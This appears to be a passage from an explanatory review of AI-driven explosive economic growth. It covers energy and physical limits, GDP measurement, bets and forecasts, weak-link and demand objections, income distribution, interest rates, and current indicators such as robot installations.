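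Measured GDP can also grow faster than the physical economy. Suppose that AI services made up a steady 1 percent of spending, that their quality-adjusted quantity rose 21-fold in a year, in line with the 2,000 percent estimate, and that nothing else changed. The economy would have grown by 20 percent at the old year's prices but by only 1 percent at the new year's. American statisticians use an average of the two, which would give 10 percent, or about 3 percent if they updated the weights every quarter. Because of choices like these, official figures might pass the threshold for explosive growth or miss it by a wide margin, even though the machines and their electricity use would be the same.

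Energy use is therefore the measure to track for physical limits. Trammell recommends it for judging how fast civilization is using up the universe's resources, and recommends other measures for other questions. He thinks machines will probably automate everything eventually, but gives even odds that GDP growth will never exceed about ten times its present rate.

### Bets on GDP and on a Dyson swarm

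People who bet on explosive growth have to agree in advance on how to measure it. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, who put up the larger share. MacAskill's side wins if American real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its earlier peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The contract names the official chain-weighted series and counts only humans as people, even if statisticians someday include AI systems in the population. A boom in robots and power plants would count only if it showed up in that series.

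*Which occurs first*, a post on LessWrong, describes another bet, made with the law professor Gabe Weil, on whether humanity will build a Dyson sphere before real GDP grows fivefold. Weil bet that the GDP growth would come first. At 3.2 percent a year, it would take 51 years. The bet defines a Dyson sphere as human power use above 17 exawatts, or 17 million terawatts. This is about 100 times the sunlight the Earth intercepts, but less than a ten-millionth of the Sun's output, so a very sparse swarm of solar collectors would be enough.

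If energy use and output both grew 30 percent a year, GDP would rise fivefold in six years and power use would pass 17 exawatts in 52 years. For the Dyson swarm to come before the fivefold rise in GDP, energy use would have to rise about 850,000-fold while output rose less than fivefold. Energy use per unit of output would then have to increase at least 170,000-fold, but it has been falling for decades. A reply to *Which occurs first* also argues, less formally, that building a Dyson sphere would itself expand the economy far more than fivefold.

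Trammell's example shows how the swarm's side could still win. A good that always made up 1/67 of spending could grow 850,000-fold and add only 23 percent to chain-weighted GDP. But Weil's side looks much safer, because the swarm's collectors, factories and launchers would have to stay that small a share of spending throughout the largest construction project in history.

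## What the timescales mean for economic forecasts

Physical limits leave room for about two decades of explosive growth on Earth, which would make the economy hundreds of times larger. Some sceptics are therefore wrong to cite these limits as a reason why explosive growth could never happen. Some enthusiasts also make a mistake when they extend a 30 percent growth rate decades ahead without checking whether the Earth could supply the energy.

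### Why the limits would not prevent a start

A year of 30 percent growth with no gain in efficiency would raise the world's energy use from 20 terawatts to only 26, far below what the Earth could supply. Erdil and Besiroglu think it "very unlikely" that fundamental physical limits would block explosive growth from AI this century. They estimate that computers on Earth could in principle perform 10^40 operations a year, enough to simulate 10^17 workers, more than ten million times the present population. Even if each simulated worker needed as much energy as a person uses today, the workforce could still grow 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

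They are a little less confident in ruling out ordinary shortages of land, energy and capital, which they call "unlikely" to block explosive growth. Growth rates have risen about 30-fold since early farming, and one new bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped rising with output. Applying a standard rule of thumb to that record gives a rough starting estimate of a 40 percent chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold again. They settle on a much lower figure because growth in their model can continue despite fairly strong diminishing returns.

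The energy figures in this part of the review are wrong, and the errors understate the case for explosive growth. The review puts the sunlight reaching the Earth at 44,000 terawatts, a quarter of the true figure, and human energy use at 40 terawatts, twice the true figure. Correcting both raises the room for growth from 1,100-fold to 8,700-fold, which adds eight years of growth at 30 percent a year.

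Limits on speed are the ones that could prevent explosive growth altogether. China has sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent in its best years. Erdil and Besiroglu think that an economy with AI to help it build could grow twice as fast as the higher figure, or about 30 percent a year. Binder's estimates for an automated economy with present technology fall on both sides of the 30 percent threshold. Whether an economy can grow that fast is much less certain than whether the Earth has enough energy.

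### What 30 percent growth until 2100 would require

Suppose that explosive growth began in 2040 and continued at 30 percent a year until 2100. Output would grow by a factor of

1.3^60 ≈ 6.9 million

At today's energy intensity, the economy would then need about 137 million terawatts, roughly 800 times the sunlight the Earth intercepts. This ignores any growth before 2040. Energy use would exceed what solar panels on all land could supply in 2062 and all intercepted sunlight in 2075, 25 years before the forecast ends.

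Such a forecast could come true if industry moved into space early enough. The Sun emits nearly three million times as much power as this economy would need. But if growth on Earth stopped in 2062, when space industry was a millionth the size of Earth's, space industry would have to grow 87 percent a year for the next 38 years. Total growth would be far below 30 percent for most of the first two decades and above it later.

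Efficiency gains could in theory keep energy use within physical limits as the economy grows. Energy intensity would have to fall by 10.5 percent a year for 60 years to keep energy use within the sunlight Earth intercepts, and by 15 percent a year to keep it within what solar panels on land could supply. It fell by 1.8 percent in 2025.

An early slowdown seems more likely. If output grew 30 percent a year from 2040 to 2062 and 3 percent a year after that, it would be about 920 times its 2040 level by 2100, an average growth rate of 12 percent a year. Davidson asks whether growth will pass 30 percent in at least one year before 2100. Forecasting that requires none of these assumptions about space or efficiency.

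### A brief episode with a lasting effect

Economists distinguish a growth effect, which permanently changes the growth rate, from a level effect, which raises output once. Explosive growth that ended at Earth's limits would be an enormous level effect. Twenty-two years at 30 percent would multiply output by about 300. Growth of 3 percent a year would take 193 years to do the same, so an economy that grew explosively and then stopped growing would stay ahead of a steadily growing one for most of two centuries. That lead would last only if sunlight or fusion supplied the energy, because fossil fuels would soon run out.

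### Who would earn the income

While the economy was expanding, competition would keep the price of electricity close to the cost of building more panels. Once panels covered all the available land, nobody could add more, so electricity would sell for whatever buyers would pay. The owners of the sites would keep the difference between that price and their costs, which economists call a scarcity rent. In Binder's design, a hectare of sunny land supplies 400 kilowatts. If computers became as efficient as the human brain, which runs on 20 watts, that hectare could power the equivalent of 20,000 brains.

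Automation can raise or lower such rents. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy with one good that machines make more and more cheaply and another, such as land, in fixed supply. In the model, the rent on the fixed good rises exactly when total spending on the automated good falls. Suppose people spend $40 of every $100 on automated goods and the price of those goods halves. If people then buy 50 percent more, they spend only $30 on them, which leaves $10 more to spend on land, and its rent rises. If they buy three times as much, they spend $60, and the rent on land falls.

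Land rents could therefore fall during the boom, while people were still eager for more machine-made goods, and rise once they had enough. In the same model, a fixed stock of computers need not earn a permanent rent. It would do so only if something limited how much work the computers could do, such as a cap on electricity or waste heat.

Wages would depend on the cost of the machines that could replace people. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. In the long run, a person's wage settles at the value of the computing resources needed to do the same work, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Wages need not fall for this to happen, because output keeps growing with the supply of computing. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that hardware matching a human brain would cost about $15,000 a year, though it could be several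 times higher. Better chips would lower both that cost and the wage. If electricity became scarce, the cost would fall less easily, and the rent on electricity would help support the wages of people who competed with machines.

Owners of machines might not do well forever. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel compare capital to water, which is extremely valuable when scarce but has few important uses left once it is abundant. Saving by the rich lowers their share of income if extra capital loses value quickly, but their share can keep rising if extra capital still has valuable uses. Some goods, such as a concert by human performers, may also require people by definition. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that, because of such goods, it is premature to conclude that robots and their owners will collect nearly all income.

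Ownership of scarce resources would matter a great deal, because the rents that benefited a household with sunny land would raise a landless household's costs. Governments would decide part of this distribution in advance, since they already license satellites and could auction orbits, tax land rents or give every citizen a share. Rents on Earth would probably peak during the slowdown after growth on the planet ended and before a large space industry offered another source of energy.

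### Interest rates and the value of acting early

A standard rule in economics links the real interest rate r to the growth of consumption per person, g:

r = δ + θg

Here δ measures people's impatience, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. If δ is 1 percent and θ is 1, growth of 2 percent a year implies an interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. High returns on investment would also raise interest rates, because investors wouldn't lend at 3 percent if they could double their money in under three years by investing in robots and factories. Interest rates would fall again once growth slowed.

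These changes would greatly affect the price of land. A plot that earned a constant $1,000 a year would be worth about $3,300 at an interest rate of 30 percent and $33,000 at 3 percent. But if the rate stayed at 30 percent for another 20 years of boom and then fell to 3 percent, the right to own the plot after the boom would be worth only about $175 today. High interest rates could therefore keep land cheap until shortly before it became scarce, though rents that rose during the boom would weaken this effect. Today's prices are hard to read as a forecast, and Erdil has said it is difficult to know what markets would look like if investors did expect human-level AI soon.

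Starting early would benefit anyone competing for a share. A dollar that grew 30 percent a year for 20 years would become $190, and waiting a year to invest it would cut the result by nearly a quarter. A country that began one doubling late would be half the size of its rival when growth stopped. After that, it could catch up only by taking land or orbits from others, or by expanding faster in space.

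Humanity as a whole has much less reason to hurry, because other galaxies become unreachable so slowly. The pressure to grow fast comes mainly from rivalry and from the people who would benefit sooner from better medicine and higher incomes. At 30 percent growth, however, governments would have between 12 and 22 years to make decisions about warming, land and ownership before the main limits on Earth became serious.

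### Forecasts of a thousandfold rise in energy use

Some forecasts are about energy use, which makes them easy to compare with physical limits. In *AI Timelines*, Habryka interviewed three forecasters in 2023: Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. He asked when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023. That is about 20,000 terawatts, the output of solar panels on all the world's land and sea. Kokotajlo's median date was 2031 and Erdil's was 2177.

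Much of this gap came from their views on AI. Kokotajlo expected AI to be able to do 99 percent of fully remote jobs within 4 years, Cotra within 13 and Erdil within 40. Erdil also distrusted arguments that lead to wild conclusions. His main example was a thousandfold rise in energy use within 10 or 20 years, because he thought someone could tell a convincing story for or against it.

Even Erdil's date of 2177 implies a sharp acceleration in energy use. To rise a thousandfold by then, energy use would have to grow an average of 4.6 percent a year. At 2025's growth rate of 1.3 percent, that rise would take about 535 years.

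Kokotajlo's date is very early even if his view of AI is right. He expected human-level AI around 2027, superintelligence within another year and a self-replicating robot economy within three years after that. Meeting his date would then require nearly ten doublings in about three years. An automated economy takes 5.4 years to reach 20,000 terawatts in the fast case, 14 years in the central case and 35 in the slow case, counting from when machines can do essentially all work.

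A commenter on *AI Timelines* gave a thousandfold rise within 10 to 20 years less than a 0.1 percent chance, calling it several orders of magnitude faster than anything in history. That is an overstatement, because by the commenter's own figures the forecast requires doublings only 9 to 18 times as fast. The fastest past doubling took 18 years, from 1960 to 1978, and the forecast needs one every year or two. The commenter's stronger point is that medium and large power plants take 5 to 10 years to build. An economy that still built them that way could not double every year. Another participant replied that nothing resembling today's industry would grow a thousandfold in 20 years, and that the forecast depends on superintelligent AI designing a much faster-growing economy.

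When the forecasters returned to the discussion in early 2025, Cotra had moved to substantially earlier dates because AI had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at tasks that take people a few hours. Kokotajlo still had 2027 as his median for human-level AI. Erdil seems to have moved his date for remote work from the mid-2060s to about 2055. His original median scenario had AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years, but AI reached that standard in less than two.

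These updates are about what AI can do. They bring the energy forecasts forward only if the construction of power plants, mines and factories also speeds up. World energy use rose by just 3 percent between 2023 and 2025.

### Forecasts of world output

On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, 52 forecasters have answered *What will real Gross World Product be in 2047* (2020). Their median forecast is $348 trillion in 2020 dollars, compared with about $95 trillion in 2025. That implies average growth of about 6 percent a year, twice the recent rate. The forecasters also give a 5 percent chance that output will exceed $100,000 trillion, roughly a thousand times the 2025 level.

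In October 2025, Metaculus' *What will real Gross World Product be in 2100* (2021) had an estimate of 396,000 trillion dollars from 27 forecasters. If energy intensity stays constant, dividing each forecast by present output gives the factor by which power use would have to grow.

| Year | Forecast (trillions of 2020 dollars) | Multiple of 2025 output | Power needed at today's energy intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
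| 2047 | 348 | 3.7 | 73 TW |
| 2100 | 396,000 | 4,200 | Nearly half of intercepted sunlight |
| 2200 | 76% chance of less than 10^15 | Less than 10^13 | Less than about half the Sun's output |

The forecast growth through 2100 equals about 32 years of explosive growth. Without large gains in efficiency, an economy of that size would need four times as much power as solar panels covering all land and sea could supply. If the forecasters considered energy, they must expect such gains or a substantial industry in space.

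The figure for 2200 comes from Metaculus' *What will real Gross World Product be in 2200* (2021), which had 11 forecasters in February 2025. They gave a 24 percent chance that output would exceed 10^15 trillion dollars, almost the same as the 23 percent forecast in 2021, despite the rapid progress of AI in between.

They also gave an 8 percent chance that output would exceed 10^85 trillion dollars. To produce that much, even an economy that used all the power of the affectable universe, which nobody could reach by 2200, would need to get about 10^50 times as much value from each unit of energy as today's economy does. An 8 percent chance looks far too high, unless the forecasters expected GDP statistics to lose any connection with physical production. Metaculus' *What will be the largest real Gross World Product* (2021) has a similar problem, giving a 28 percent chance that output will exceed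 the same threshold within the next billion years. These long-range forecasts are weak evidence because they had so few participants, who had no prospect of being scored in their lifetimes.

### Objections based on ideas and weak links

The economist Samuel Hammond disputes the growth models themselves in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). He argues that explosive growth follows trivially from the assumption that machines and AI workers can multiply without diminishing returns. Research is also getting harder. A study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues finds that American research productivity halves every 13 years.

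Erdil and Besiroglu's model already includes that study. In the model, growth keeps accelerating if

β + ρ > 1

where β is the percentage rise in output from 1 percent more machines and AI workers, and ρ is the eventual percentage rise in technology from 1 percent more research. Bloom's results put ρ at about 0.32, so β has to exceed only 0.68. Hammond doubts that 0.32 would hold in an economy so unlike today's and expects it to fall towards zero. This is a good reason to doubt that growth would keep accelerating. It is a weaker objection to growth at a steady 30 percent, because Binder's calculations let factories copy themselves with no new inventions at all.

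Hammond also points out that increasing returns in one industry don't necessarily produce increasing returns across the economy. A pizzeria that reinvests its profits can grow quickly until people tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza may not help make hamburgers. He expects AI to cause a large but temporary increase in growth and struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30 percent. His view is compatible with a short explosion, although he would probably expect a smaller one.

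Other economists think the last few tasks that machines can't do will limit growth across the economy. If a factory can weld a million car bodies a day but inspect only a hundred, it can sell only a hundred cars a day. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links. If automation continues as it has in the past, growth in their model reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In a second version, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, and income becomes infinite around 2060. Physical limits would stop that growth before income became infinite, but even in this version, growth explodes only after machines take over the last weak links.

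Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that the paper still assumes automation will be too slow. The paper's fastest scenario reaches 13 percent growth by 2040, whereas the blogger expects at least 30 percent by then. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces most of the disagreement to weak links. In a separate paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) says that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

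A formula in Erdil and Besiroglu's review shows how much growth weak links would allow. If a fraction f of tasks still needs people, and machines can do all the others in unlimited amounts, output can rise by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The table gives the total rise in output and, in brackets, how many years of 30 percent growth it would allow.

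| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64 million (69) | 36,000 (40) | 89 (17) |
| 10% | 1 million (53) | 3,200 (31) | 32 (13) |
| 25% | 4,100 (32) | 130 (18) | 8 (8) |

Erdil and Besiroglu think values near 0.7 are realistic, with 5 to 10 percent of tasks left to people. In that case, Earth's physical limits would end growth before the weak links did. Jones and Tonetti cite a recent estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labour. At 0.45, with a tenth of tasks left to people, output could rise 66-fold. That would allow 16 years of explosive growth, and the weak links would end it slightly before most of the physical limits would. These gains could also arrive too slowly to be explosive. A 66-fold rise over 80 years averages only 5.4 percent a year.

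Most economists expect far slower growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists that ended in February 2026. Their median forecast for American growth in 2050 was 2.5 percent a year. It rose to only 3.5 percent in a scenario where, by 2030, robots can do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. Their 80 percent interval for that scenario ran from 1 to 7 percent. According to the working paper behind the survey (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

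Some of the economists cited shortages of energy and chips, and the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories. These constraints limit the speed of growth and could in principle keep it low. But 3.5 percent seems too low as a central forecast for a world with such capable robots, because it implies that cheap robot labour would hardly speed up factory construction. The economists may have doubted that the robots would spread quickly, or expected war and political turmoil to offset the gains.

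### Objections based on demand and choice

People might not want enough extra output to keep growth explosive. Northwestern economist Ben Jones told Understanding AI that even if every car drove itself, congestion would limit how fast anyone could travel. Hammond makes a similar point about medicine, since cancer can only be cured once. In the same article, the economist Anton Korinek expects much of the growth to come from better and newer goods instead of larger quantities. But Jones conceded that robots with human-level physical and mental abilities could produce "really rapid growth".

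Hammond adds that an economy cannot keep investing without consumers. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would exceed consumption, profits would collapse, and the result would resemble China's empty housing developments. This could happen if investors misjudged demand. But the boom could last as long as investors correctly expected someone to use the output later, and governments competing for military power might fund it even without consumers.

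A preference for human service could also slow measured growth, but Carl Shulman argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that people would have to give up a lot of their own time to buy such services. If incomes were roughly equal, parents would have to work about an hour to pay a human nanny for an hour, while a robot nanny would be almost free and might be better. Many people would probably still pay for some human company, but that would not hold back physical production.

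A society might also choose to grow more slowly to protect the climate, keep wild land or give itself time to make better decisions. Physical calculations are least useful for judging this objection. At 10 percent growth a year, energy use would take 60 years to exceed what solar panels on all land could supply, compared with 22 years at 30 percent.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such restraint would last. Between the 1780s and 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and restricting machinery exports, but smugglers took both abroad, and Parliament eventually repealed the laws. This shows how hard it is to stop a profitable technology from spreading, but vast fields of solar panels would be much harder to hide than smuggled machinery.

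### How far the economy is from an explosive path

No broad measure of the world economy shows explosive growth as of late 2026. The table compares the latest growth rates with the 2.6-year doubling time of 30 percent annual growth. The first three figures come from the IEA, the fourth from Conversable Economist and the last from the International Federation of Robotics.

| Indicator | Latest yearly growth | Doubling time at that rate |
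|---|---|---|
| World output (2025) | 3.1% | 23 years |
| World energy use (2025) | 1.3% | 54 years |
| Data centres' electricity use (2025) | 17% | 4.4 years |
| American AI computing capacity | More than 200% | Less than 8 months |
| Industrial robots installed (2024) | About 0% | None |

AI computing is expanding much faster than an explosive path requires, but it is still a small part of the economy. According to Shulman, decades of rapid growth in computing have had little effect on output because computers could do only a small share of the work. Each doubling of the world's computing has raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. If AI became a general substitute for workers, he would expect each doubling of computing to raise revenue by close to a full doubling, or more. Revenue per unit of computing is therefore a useful early sign of this change,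 since it would respond before factories and power plants had time to expand.

Robot production is furthest behind. Factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, almost as many as in 2023, and most of them are arms that repeat a few movements. If general-purpose robots worked around the clock at human speed, about 800 million could match the working hours of the world's 3.5 billion workers. Starting from 542,000 a year, manufacturers would need 23 years to build that many if production grew 30 percent a year, or 10 to 11 years if it doubled every year.

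In Binder's model of the transition, utilities expand much more slowly than machinery, so energy use would probably be one of the last indicators to rise. World energy use could still look almost normal in the first year or two of an industrial explosion. A sustained jump in orders for robots, machine tools and electrical equipment would be an earlier warning.
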